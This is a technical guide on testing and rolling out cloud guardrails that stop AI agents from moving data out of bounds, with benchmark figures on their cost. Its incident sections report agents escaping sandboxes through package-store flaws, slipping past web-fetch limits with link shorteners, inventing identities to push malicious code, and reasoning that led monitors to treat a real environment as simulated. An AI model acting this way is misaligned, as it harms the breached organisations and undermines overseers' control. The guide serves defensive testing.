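An engineer writing for InfoQ suggests allowing four to six weeks for the first step in a large organisation, after finding dozens of undocumented uses of service accounts in old systems, batch jobs and links to outside companies. On AWS, IAM's last-accessed data shows the lender which services each account uses, and CloudTrail shows which API calls the account makes. CloudTrail leaves out individual S3 uploads by default, so the lender has to turn on data events before it starts logging.

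In the third step, someone has to decide whether each request that the rules would have refused needs an exception. Google suggests asking whether the identity should be calling the service, and whether it should be able to do so from outside the perimeter. Some log entries have no email address because IAM also refused the request. These may come from a stranger who mistyped a bucket name, and they need no exception.

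Providers disagree about where to enforce first. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* recommends creating an organisational unit for the new policy and moving accounts into it one at a time or in small numbers. For RCPs, AWS suggests starting with individual test accounts and working up the organisation's hierarchy. Google suggests protecting business-critical workloads before less critical ones. That order is easier to follow on Google Cloud, where a dry run can reveal most problems in advance. On AWS, the lender could start with a test account that resembles production, then enforce the policies early on its most valuable assets, which have few data flows to break.

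The last step differs by cloud. A new AWS account normally starts at the root of the organisation, where an SCP attached only to an organisational unit doesn't cover it. The lender can attach the tested SCP to the root or have its account-creation process place each account in the right unit. On Google Cloud, the project-creation process should add each project to a perimeter. On Azure, the policy shown earlier already refuses new storage accounts that are open to the public network.

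### Trial modes on the three clouds

| Control | Trial available | What happens to a request that breaks the draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| Google service perimeter | Dry run | Google allows it and logs it, if the current perimeter allows it |
| Azure Policy | `audit` effect | Azure makes the change and writes an Activity log entry |
| Azure Policy | `DoNotEnforce` setting | Azure makes the change and reports whether it complies, with no Activity log entry |
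| Azure Network Security Perimeter | Transition mode, formerly learning mode | The resource's own firewall decides |
| AWS SCP | **No live trial**; a simulator | AWS refuses it as soon as the policy applies |
| AWS RCP | **No live trial**, and the simulator doesn't support RCPs | AWS refuses it as soon as the policy applies |

Google Cloud's *Dry run mode for service perimeters* describes the dry run as a second evaluation of each request, against a draft perimeter. The dry run logs only requests that the current perimeter allows and the draft would block, so it can test a stricter rule but not a looser one. If the perimeter already blocks the lender's monthly report to a partner, a dry run can't confirm that a new egress rule would let the report through. Access levels have no dry run of their own, so to test a change to one, the lender has to create a new access level and attach it to the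 draft perimeter.

Enforcing the draft can take up to 30 minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Manage dry run configurations*, and some requests may fail in the meantime. One command enforces every draft in the organisation's access policy at once, including any that colleagues haven't finished, so the lender should normally enforce one perimeter at a time.

For Azure Policy, Microsoft's *Safe deployment of Azure Policy assignments* recommends auditing in the least critical region, widening the audit to all regions, then changing the effect to deny and widening again. One step confusingly starts the deny phase at "Tier 0", the guide's name for the most critical locations, but the sample code starts it in the region audited first, which is safer. `DoNotEnforce` suits a quick check of existing resources, but Microsoft's *Adopt policy-driven guardrails* notes that it leaves no Activity log entries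 for later review.

Azure's transition mode offers weaker protection than its name might suggest. Microsoft's *Transition to a network security perimeter in Azure* explains that when no perimeter rule allows a connection, the resource's existing firewall settings can still allow it. If the lender turns on diagnostic logs, they show which connections depended on those settings. Microsoft warns that attackers could use resources in this mode to exfiltrate data, so the lender should set an end date before it starts. It should also check two side effects:

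- A resource that was closed to the public network starts to follow the perimeter's inbound rules when it joins, so a broad rule could open it even in transition mode.
- Enforced mode ignores the "trusted service" exceptions that let some other Azure services connect, as Microsoft states in its storage documentation. A service that relied on one will lose access.

AWS customers have to combine several partial methods to test a rule. AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* says the simulator evaluates SCPs, including their conditions, but uses no real values from production. The lender's upload rule depends on `aws:ResourceOrgID`, and the web console can't set a value for a key that appears only in an SCP. Without it, the simulator would probably report that the rule blocks uploads even to the lender's own buckets. The lender should supply the value through the command line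 or the API instead.

Turbot (2025), a vendor of cloud-governance software, tests draft SCPs against individual events. In its example, an edited SCP allows an event but a second SCP still blocks it, which someone checking only the edited policy would miss. For RCPs, AWS says IAM Access Analyzer can check whether a policy prevents unintended access. The lender also needs to know what legitimate work an RCP would block, which it can investigate by attaching the RCP to a test account and searching CloudTrail for access-denied errors.

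The lender can also write an SCP that applies only to roles with a certain tag, then tag one agent's role at a time. It should remove the tag condition at the end of the rollout, because otherwise anyone who can remove the tag can exempt a role from the rule.

### Flows that a trial misses

A trial shows only what happens while it runs. If the lender's trial lasts six weeks, a job that runs once every 91 days has about a 46% chance of appearing in it, and a yearly audit has about a 12% chance. Quarter-end jobs also tend to run in the same few days, so a badly timed trial can miss all of them. Disaster recovery may not happen during the trial, so a rule that blocks it may go unnoticed until it does so in an emergency.

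The lender can reduce this risk by running rare jobs on purpose. Google tells teams to run every use case inside the dry-run perimeter at an agreed time, covering all code that might call Google APIs. For the lender, that would include producing a quarter-end report and restoring a backup.

Agents are harder to profile than fixed programs. A payroll program makes much the same calls every month until someone changes its code. An agent chooses how to reach its goal, and may choose differently when a tool fails or the company installs a new model. For example, when Azure SRE Agent needed to read an image, it found a text-recognition website that might not have appeared in six weeks of earlier logs.

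A trial mode also can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal, because it lets every request through. Once the rule is in force, the agent may look for another way to finish the task and try destinations that never appeared in the trial. (A later section covers how denials affect agents' performance.) The lender should give its agents typical tasks in a test account where the rule is already in force, and run each task several times because an agent may approach the same task differently each time. It should repeat these runs after any change to the model, prompt or tools.

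### An access policy that stopped virtual machines

A rule of this kind caused a serious outage at Microsoft in February 2026. An automated job was turning off anonymous access to storage accounts that Microsoft manages, to reduce the risk of exposing data. Some of those accounts are public on purpose, because virtual machines download set-up software from them. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a data synchronisation problem caused the job to block anonymous access to some of these public accounts, and customers in several regions could no longer reliably create or scale virtual machines.

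| Time from first impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 minutes | Monitoring detects rising failures in some regions |
| 3 hours 15 minutes | Engineers identify and disable the job |
| 6 hours 5 minutes | Blocked work resumes all at once and overloads the service that issues machine identities |
| 6 hours 27 minutes | Engineers finish reopening the storage accounts |
| 12 hours 2 minutes | All services recover |

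Automatic retries made the overload worse. Engineers added capacity twice, but that didn't fix the problem, so they removed all traffic from the identity service and then gradually restored the traffic.

GitHub (2026) reports that its hosted build machines were unavailable for 3 hours and 45 minutes, and that the outage also affected its Copilot coding agent. Build machines that customers ran themselves on other providers kept working.

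Microsoft had rolled the policy out region by region, but a defect in the health assessment let the error spread quickly to many regions. A staged rollout depends on a reliable signal to stop, so the lender should check that its monitoring can detect a deliberately broken test workload before using that monitoring to approve the next stage.

The public storage accounts were in effect exceptions to Microsoft's policy, and the job failed to recognise them. If the lender's own list of exceptions is missing or suddenly much shorter, its deployment system should stop and leave the existing rules in place. The lender should also practise reversing a rule and letting blocked work resume gradually.

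### How to grant an exception

An exception is a recorded, limited permission to cross a guardrail. Suppose the lender wants a reporting job to send monthly loan totals to a partner:

| Part of the request | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requester | The manager of the reporting team |
| Approvers | The owner of the loan data and a member of the platform team |
| Identity | The reporting job's own role, which no other job uses |
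| Scope | Uploads to one partner account, containing totals only |
| Owner | A named person who answers for the exception while it lasts |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 |
| Removal | Automatic, with a warning to the owner two weeks earlier |

Only a person should be able to submit an exception request. An agent can draft one when its action is refused, but a hijacked agent could write a persuasive case for sending data to an attacker, so approvers should check the identity, action and destination in the refusal log instead of relying on the agent's explanation. The data owner and the platform team should both approve the request, because the owner can judge the harm from a leak and the platform team can judge how far the change would open the boundary. Neither approver should be the requester.

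An exception should expire when the work that needs it ends, such as at the end of a contract. If the work has no set end date, the lender could limit the exception to 90 days and renew it only if logs show that someone still uses it. Advance warning matters because an unexpected expiry could break the monthly report and lead the team to ask for permanent access next time.

Staff also need to know that the rule and the exception process exist. AWS notes that developers who don't know about a restriction waste time working out why their requests fail. Agents have a similar problem, so a refusal from the lender's proxy or gateway should state that the block is deliberate and retrying won't help.

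Some exceptions are broader than they need to be. The `notScopes` setting in Azure Policy lets administrators exclude whole parts of the resource tree. A sample policy from the security vendor Native uses it to exclude a resource group for an old migration project, which exempts everything in that group. The `notScopes` entry contains only the group's path, so the lender would have to record the exception's owner and expiry date elsewhere and schedule its removal.

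### Exemption tags and how to guard them

On AWS, a company can mark an exempt role with a tag, a label made of a name and a value, and write the SCP to look for that tag. This avoids a long list of roles in the policy. The lender could replace its earlier upload rule with this SCP:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "DenyOutsideUploadsWithoutException",
      "Effect": "Deny",
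      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": {
          "aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-exampleorgid",
          "aws:PrincipalTag/upload-exception": "partner-report"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "LimitExceptionToPartner",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
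          "aws:PrincipalTag/upload-exception": "partner-report"
        },
        "StringNotEquals": {
          "aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-exampleorgid",
          "aws:ResourceAccount": "111122223333"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "EndException",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "aws:PrincipalTag/upload-exception": "partner-report"
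        },
        "StringNotEquals": {
          "aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-exampleorgid"
        },
        "DateGreaterThan": {
          "aws:CurrentTime": "2027-03-31T23:59:59Z"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

`DenyOutsideUploadsWithoutException` blocks an upload only if the destination is outside the organisation and the role lacks the tag. `LimitExceptionToPartner` prevents the tagged role from uploading to any outside account except the partner's. `EndException` ends the exception after 31 March, even if the job that should remove the tag fails. None of these statements blocks uploads to the lender's own buckets. If the agent's traffic goes through an endpoint whose policy allows only the lender's own buckets, that policy needs a matching exception.

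Anyone who can put this tag on a role can grant the exception, so the lender has to control the tag as strictly as the SCP. A separate SCP should deny the following to everyone except the platform team's role:

- creating a role or user with the tag
- adding the tag to an existing role or user, or removing it
- supplying the tag when starting a session, since AWS also accepts tags that apply only to one session

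The comparison should ignore case, because AWS treats IAM tag names that differ only in case as identical. The lender also has to control who can use or change the tagged role, because an agent with permission to run code under that role would get the exception without changing the tag. Likewise, if the SCP recognises the platform team's role by name, only that team should be able to create, change or use a role with that name.

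### Break-glass access

Break-glass access is emergency access that suspends a guardrail for a short time and raises an alarm. The lender could use it if a rule stopped engineers from restoring the loan system from a backup:

1. An engineer on call asks for the emergency role and gives the incident number.
2. A second person approves the request.
3. The access system grants the role for one hour and immediately alerts the security team and the data's owner.
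4. The role suspends one guardrail in one account, while the other guardrails stay on.
5. Access ends automatically, and any extension needs a new approval.
6. The next working day, someone who wasn't involved reviews what the engineer did.

No agent should be able to request or use the emergency role. The engineer should use it in a session separate from any coding assistant, because an assistant running in the same session could act with the emergency permissions.

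The procedure must also work when ordinary systems are down. If the emergency role needs the company's usual login service, a fault in that service blocks the repair. A perimeter change on Google Cloud may take 30 minutes to apply, so the lender should write the emergency ingress rule in advance for an identity that nobody can use without approval.

If a faulty SCP causes a lockout on AWS, an administrator in the management account can detach it, because SCPs don't restrict that account. Turning off SCPs for the whole organisation would also end the lockout, but AWS would detach every SCP, and turning the feature back on would restore only FullAWSAccess. The lender should keep a record of where each policy belongs so that it can reattach them all.

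### Finding the cause of a failure

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden access-denied errors in many accounts | A new rule, an expired exception, or the removal of FullAWSAccess without a replacement | Compare the time of the first error with recent policy changes, then look for an allow at every level of the tree |
| Errors for a short time after a Google perimeter change | The change is still taking effect | Wait 30 minutes and test again |
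| Failed package installs | The allowlist omits a site that the installer uses, or an AWS rule blocks a bucket that AWS owns | Find the refused address in the proxy log, then check the SCP and endpoint policy |
| An agent that retries without end | Its software treats a deliberate refusal as a temporary fault | Count identical refusals within one task and read the error that the agent receives |
| A growing exception list | The rule is too broad, the zone map is wrong, or exceptions don't expire | Group exceptions by action and destination, and count those that nobody has used in 90 days |
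| A deployment that only administrators can complete | The administrator's identity is exempt from a rule that applies to the release system | Compare the two identities' accounts, tags, permissions and networks |

The software that runs an agent should limit retries, because the model may keep trying small variations of a blocked request. For example, the software could pause the task and send the error to a person after the same rule blocks two requests. This also reduces the surge of waiting requests when someone fixes the rule.

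If many exceptions allow the same action to the same destination, the lender has probably forbidden a flow that its business needs. It should add that flow to the zone map with proper conditions and then delete the separate exceptions.

When the rule blocks part of a deployment and an administrator has to finish it, the problem is easy to overlook because the release still goes out. But staff may start using administrator credentials for routine work, or they may give those credentials to the release system, and then anyone who hijacked that system could bypass the rule. The lender should give the release system an exception for only the blocked action and confirm that it can finish the next deployment without an administrator.

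## Testing whether forbidden movement is stopped

Even after an organisation attaches and enables a guardrail, data may cross the boundary because of a mistyped identifier, a forgotten network route or a service the rule doesn't cover. Four kinds of evidence help find such gaps: mathematical analysis of the policies, live probes, logs of refused requests, and simulated exfiltration with harmless marked data.

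### Proofs about policies

Sample requests test only those samples, but the lender's upload rule has to hold for every bucket in the world. IAM Access Analyzer, AWS's tool for checking permissions, reasons about all possible requests at once. John Backes and colleagues at AWS described the method behind it in 2018, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. To check that no outsider can read files in zone C, the method works roughly like this:

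1. Software turns the policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows.
2. A second formula describes what must never happen, here a read by someone outside the organisation.
3. A solver searches for a request that makes both formulas true.
4. If the solver finds one, the policy has a gap and the request is an example of it. If the solver proves that none exists, the policy allows no such read.

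The same method can compare two versions of a policy, as AWS does for Cedar rules.

Access Analyzer can list which of the company's resources outsiders can reach, and which of the company's identities can reach a chosen resource. The lender could use these lists to check O to C, A to C and D to C. They don't show whether an agent can write to an outsider's bucket, because that bucket isn't one of the company's resources. A proof also covers only the policies in the analysis, so it can't detect an open network route, a database login that bypasses IAM or an email to the wrong person.

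### Live probes

A probe attempts a forbidden movement in the running system. It has to start inside the agent's own runtime, because an attempt from an engineer's laptop tests a different identity and network. If the agent has a separate browser or code interpreter, each needs its own probes.

A probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to the guardrail. If the lender tests its upload rule with a role that has no permission to write to any bucket, AWS will refuse the upload with or without the rule. A guardrail has to hold no matter what permissions someone grants at lower levels, so the test role should have broad permissions and the outside bucket should accept its files, leaving only the guardrail to stop the upload. The lender should then check that the refusal came from that rule.

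Boundary-Bench, which Davidovich and colleagues released in August 2026 to measure how restrictions affect coding agents, has a useful design for such checks. Before an agent starts, its software runs three sets of probes in the new sandbox:

- Direct probes attempt each denied operation and confirm that it fails.
- Adversarial probes attempt the same operations by indirect means, such as through another program that the first one starts.
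- Enablement probes confirm that permitted operations still succeed.

If a required probe gives the wrong result, the software discards the sandbox and builds another. If it can't put a restriction in place, it doesn't run the agent. It also removes the probes' files so that the agent doesn't find them.

The enablement probes matter because a sandbox with a broken network connection would pass the other network tests. The adversarial probes cover only methods that someone has thought of, and Davidovich and colleagues state that they measured the downsides of the restrictions, not how well they work as security. Their file rules prevent tampering but not reading, so the lender would need extra probes that try to read credentials and other agents' files.

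### Why a clean log proves little

Logs of refused requests show which rules are active, whose work they interrupt and which agents keep trying. An empty log is much harder to interpret because it could mean that nobody attempted a forbidden movement, that the request took a route nobody logs, or that there is no rule. For example, the unrestricted setting in Boundary-Bench produces no refusals because it forbids no requests.

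Logs can also be incomplete. Under Boundary-Bench's strictest policy, Davidovich and colleagues counted refusals only in the 2,051 of 3,204 trials where they could verify that the record was complete. A third of these 2,051 trials had at least one refusal. Trials that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 network refusals each, mostly because agents kept trying, so a large number of refusals may come from a few persistent agents.

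The victims of a leak may not notice it either. Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during the tests mentioned earlier. Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had detected the activity, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found the incidents by searching the records of 141,006 test runs, but the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in that set. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

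An agent's reasoning can also mislead monitoring software that reads it. Anthropic tested its newer after-the-fact monitors on these incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The lender's alarms should therefore depend on where data goes, not on the agent's explanation.

To make a quiet log more informative, the lender can send one known forbidden request from each zone every day and check that the refusal and the alarm appear. If they do, the logging worked on that route that day.

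### Simulated exfiltration with marked data

In a simulated exfiltration, the lender places invented records in a zone and checks whether they arrive somewhere they shouldn't. Each record contains a marker found nowhere else, such as a made-up applicant's name. The records should resemble real ones in size and format, because a filter might block a short test message but let a scanned passport through, or the reverse.

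The lender also needs its own receivers outside its boundary, including a cloud account, a website and a mailbox. Before the test, it should send a marker to each from a place where the transfer is allowed. Otherwise a broken receiver would make every guardrail look effective. During the test, the lender should record whether the marker arrived, because a command can succeed even when the copy fails, as in Google's BigQuery exercise.

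A script can repeat the same attempt exactly. The lender should also give a real agent a task in which the material it reads contains a harmless planted instruction to send a marked record to a receiver. The agent may summarise or encode the record, so searching for the exact marker isn't enough. The lender should also investigate any unexpected contact with a receiver.

These tests can cause harm if the boundary is open. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators of models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the sandbox's isolation before every evaluation. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, and is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely. It runs without internet access and, ideally, inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also asks evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as telling the model not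 to use the internet, because a claim that it has no access may be false.

### A test plan for the eleven forbidden flows

For each forbidden flow in the lender's five-zone map, someone in the source zone should try to send a marked item, and someone in the destination zone should try to fetch it. A rule that blocks sending may not block fetching. On AWS, for example, blocking the flow from P to D requires both an SCP and an RCP. The lender should make both attempts over the network and through the cloud provider's API.

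The indirect routes through permitted flows need tests too. For each forbidden flow, the table gives the shortest indirect route, or one of the shortest, and the conditions that should stop its misuse.

| Flow | Marked item | Indirect route | Conditions under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to P | Harmless script | A, D, P | No release without tests and a person's approval |
| A to C | Code that requests a forbidden change to a test file | A, D, P, C | Release approval; the broker's fixed operations |
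| D to C | The same code, started in development | D, P, C | Release approval; fixed operations |
| D to O | Invented source file | D, A, O | Allowlist; no file uploads |
| P to A | Invented loan application | P, O, A | Replies only to the right applicant; allowlist |
| P to D | Invented loan application | P, O, A, D | The same conditions, then code review |
| C to A | Invented identity document | C, P, O, A | Only the applicant's own file; allowlist |
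| C to D | Invented identity document | C, P, O, A, D | The same conditions, then code review |
| C to O | Invented identity document | C, P, O | Only the applicant's own file; daily cap |
| O to D | Harmless package with a planted fault | O, A, D | Malware scan; code review |
| O to C | Document with a planted instruction to delete a test file | O, P, C | Upload limits; no deletions |

To test C to O, the tester can log in as one invented applicant and ask the support agent for another applicant's file. The lender's own administrators install signed updates to the broker, so the D to C test should allow for these and confirm that C rejects an unsigned update.

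If the first condition on a route stops the marker, the test doesn't reach the later ones, so the lender should run it again from the middle of the route, as though the first condition had failed. The lender should also test limits at their exact values. If C may return 10,000 files a day, it should return file 10,000 and refuse the next.

The basic plan has 42 tests: a send, a fetch and one indirect route for each of the eleven flows, plus a check that each of the nine permitted flows still works. Each extra runtime, network path or condition adds more tests.

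### What the 2026 incidents show about boundaries

Several AI laboratories reported in 2026 that models under test had acted on real systems. The models often had fewer safeguards than public versions and faced tasks that rewarded breaking into computers, so the incidents can't show how often a lender's agent would do the same. They are better evidence of how a boundary can be missing, too wide or broken.

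In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's production data. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and lists checking every internet path beforehand among the measures that could have prevented them. Trying to reach a harmless outside address before the run would probably have revealed the open connection.

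**Boundaries can be set too wide.** The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval for it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

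Probes would not have caught this, because the network was working as AISI had configured it. AISI said it had accepted the risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is adding narrower network controls. The equivalent for the lender is to review the nine permitted flows whenever its agents become more capable.

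AISI's numbers also help in deciding how many times to repeat an agent test. If 8% of runs misbehave, ten runs have about a 43% chance of showing nothing, and it takes about 35 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. This calculation assumes independent runs, which AISI's were not, since some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online. The rate also varied greatly by model, so a good result with one model is weak evidence about its replacement. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44.

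Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports further cases with minimal real-world impact. In some, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, which suggests that its access was too wide. In others, it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

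OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated. The sandbox had no general internet access, but agents could reach an internal package store that connected to the internet to fetch software. They got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the store, then entered systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, and obtained limited private data.

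Staff had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent getting disallowed internet access, but the people who handled a later security incident didn't learn how significant that was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents regained internet access on 8 July, the same day the company rebuilt the package store. A repair can close the known route but leave another open through the same service.

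The lender can test what happens when one layer fails, because testing only known bypasses would not reliably reveal unknown flaws. For example, it could give testers control of a copy of its package store and see whether they can reach the internet from there. If they can, the sandbox depends on the store having no serious flaws. OpenAI says its new controls should prevent a single compromise of this kind from giving access to the internet, and it is automating continuous tests of its network boundaries.

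Tests should also include tasks that the agent can't complete. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised in the package store. Anthropic has since added a misconfigured task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. In a closed test environment, the lender could ask its coding agent to install a package that the approved store doesn't have, and watch what it tries next.

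### How thin the research is

Published research is little help in predicting whether a particular boundary will stop forbidden data movement. Rashidi's July 2026 survey of execution security for coding agents placed only one of its 39 papers under network egress control. That paper studies messages between agents. Its method converts incoming messages into a fixed format and limits the detail in outgoing ones, and the paper reports far fewer successful attacks in simulations. Whether an egress allowlist or a cloud perimeter stops a file from leaving is a different problem.

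The count probably understates the existing work. Rashidi's listed search terms include "sandbox" and "access control" but not "egress" or "exfiltration", though Rashidi added terms during the search. Rashidi also put each paper in only one category, so a paper whose sandbox filters web traffic is counted under isolation. The survey wasn't designed to cover cloud perimeters.

It also found that none of the five papers on isolation and six on access control compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark, and that researchers tested their defences against attacks they had built themselves. Pirch and colleagues attacked real agent systems, but their sample was small. An organisation's own tests will usually be better evidence about its boundary than any published success rate.

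### Acceptance criteria

The lender should let agents work with real data only if all of these are true:

1. Every direct attempt at the eleven forbidden flows fails because of the intended guardrail, even when the test identity has generous permissions.
2. No marked item reaches a forbidden zone or an outside receiver by an indirect route, and the receivers work.
3. All nine permitted flows work, and each refuses a request just beyond its limits.
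4. Every refused test appears in the logs with the identity, action and destination, and raises an alarm where the lender expects one.
5. C to A, C to D and C to O stay closed when testers disable or take over any single control.
6. The agent can't start if its pre-run probes fail or don't finish.
7. Someone on call can stop the agent, and does so in a practice alert. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

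One failure is enough to reject a fixed rule, because the request that got through will get through again. Agent behaviour varies between runs, so the lender has to choose how rare a problem it wants to detect. If runs are independent, about 60 give a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs, and about 300 give the same chance for behaviour that occurs in 1%. Even if an agent never attempts a forbidden transfer in 300 runs, the guardrail has to pass its own probes.

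The fifth criterion is the most expensive, and some designs will fail it. For example, an Azure runtime may rely on a single firewall to block outsiders' storage accounts. The lender could add a second barrier, keep crown-jewel data away from that runtime, or have a named executive accept the risk until a fixed date.

### When to test again

No published study settles how often to repeat these tests. This schedule is a reasonable start for the lender:

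| When | What to test |
|---|---|
| Before each agent run in a new sandbox | Direct, adversarial and enablement probes |
| Every day | One known refusal and alarm from each zone |
| Before a policy change | Analysis of what the new version would newly allow |
| After a change to a policy, network, gateway or allowlist | Every affected flow, once the change has taken effect |
| After a change to the model, prompt or tools | Repeated agent runs with marked data, including impossible tasks |
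| When an exception expires | The movement that it allowed |
| Every three months | All 42 tests, plus the tests with one control disabled |
| After a boundary failure | The failed route and every other route through the same service, before agents resume |

The daily and pre-run tests can run automatically. The quarterly tests need people who didn't write the rules, because someone who forgot a route when writing them is likely to forget it again when testing.

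## What the guardrails cost in flexibility, money and agent performance

Guardrails cost money to run, and they can make agents slower, more expensive and less likely to finish a task. The most detailed measurement of these effects is Boundary-Bench, in which Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 models, each paired with a harness (the software that runs an agent's loop). The 89 tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public set of command-line jobs such as compiling a program, training a small model or repairing a code repository. Each pair attempted each task three times under each of three policies, for 9,612 runs in total.

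| Policy | Administrator (root) rights | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Yes | Writable | Open |
| Non-root | No | Ordinary user's permissions | Open |
| Strict | No, with further limits on regaining them | Read-only outside a few working folders | Allowlist of 205 domains |

Under the strict policy, every agent's task success rate fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its cost rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%.

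| Model | Solved, unrestricted | Solved, strict | Change in total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | +167% | $0.63 to **$1.85** |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | +29% | $0.61 to $0.89 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 67.8% | +19% | $4.50 to $6.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 63.3% | +33% | $1.85 to $2.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 65.2% | +35% | $3.12 to $5.00 |
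| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 44.2% | +36% | $0.36 to $0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 63.3% | +23% | $0.35 to $0.54 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 40.4% | +34% | $0.39 to $0.74 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 54.7% | +47% | $0.39 to $0.75 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 55.8% | +31% | $0.46 to $0.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | +16% | $0.21 to **$0.32** |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | +21% | $1.74 to $2.82 |

The last column is the cost of one pass through all 89 tasks divided by the number solved, so it includes the cost of failed tasks. For example, a pass with Grok 4.5 cost $46.20 and solved about 73 tasks without restrictions, while a pass under the strict policy cost $123.49 and solved about 67.

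An organisation that compares models without applying its own restrictions could pick the wrong one. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost the same per solved task in the open sandbox, but Grok cost about twice as much under the strict policy. Results also depend on the harness, as Grok lost 7.1 points in its own harness, Grok Build, but 13.9 in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Fable 5's figures partly reflect Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety system passed 29.9% of Fable's requests to that model.

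### Impossible tasks and the loss of root

Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible under the strict policy. Six require writing to a part of the system that the policy makes read-only, for example to install a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, which is not on the allowlist. These seven tasks account for roughly five to seven points of each agent's loss.

Some agents spent heavily on the seven tasks. In one pass, Grok 4.5 spent about $1.28 on them without restrictions and $47.85 under the strict policy, and the difference accounts for about 60% of its total cost increase. For the other agents, the share ranged from about 6% to 87%. A spending limit on each task, or the retry limit suggested earlier, would have avoided much of this waste.

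The other 82 tasks show how agents perform when a permitted solution exists:

| Result on the 82 tasks | Unrestricted | Non-root | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing root rights, without any network limits, accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. Four agents did slightly better under the strict policy than under the non-root one, but differences that small could be due to chance.

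An agent with root inside its runtime still can't send data out if a boundary outside the runtime blocks it. Azure SRE Agent's microVM works this way. An organisation could therefore let its agents keep root and avoid much of the loss. This would be unsafe if the firewall ran inside the sandbox, as it did in Boundary-Bench, because an agent with root could turn it off.

The last 1.8 points reflect the combined effect of limits on the network, files and privileges, applied to agents that had already lost root access. Davidovich and colleagues did not test network limits alone.

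### How a blocked step raises the cost

When a rule blocked them, agents rarely gave up and usually looked for a permitted way to get the same result, which took more time and more calls to the model.

Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the strict policy. Under the policy, its success rate stayed at about 84% for building a compiler but fell from 90% to 29% for training an image classifier. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. Almost all of the increase came from workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

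Some workarounds produced the right answer but still failed the task. One statistics task needed a package for the programming language R, and the policy blocked the main sites for R packages. Agents tried one mirror site after another until they found the package in an approved operating-system repository. Nearly all then calculated the correct results. But each agent had installed the package in a private folder where a new R session couldn't find it, so all 36 attempts failed the final check. Without restrictions, 89% of attempts had passed.

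Across the 82 tasks, timeouts made up about 59% of the extra failures and wrong solutions about 37%. Successful runs took 13% longer and used 26% more tokens than matching unrestricted runs. The token increase was far smaller than for CaMeL, which reportedly used 2.8 times as many tokens on a different benchmark.

Repeated requests added to the work. About 62% of refused network requests were for a destination already refused in the same run, although some of these came from installers that retry automatically. The agents had no warning about the restrictions, and the proxy returned only a "forbidden" code. There were no repeat attempts after errors that looked final, such as those caused by a read-only disk.

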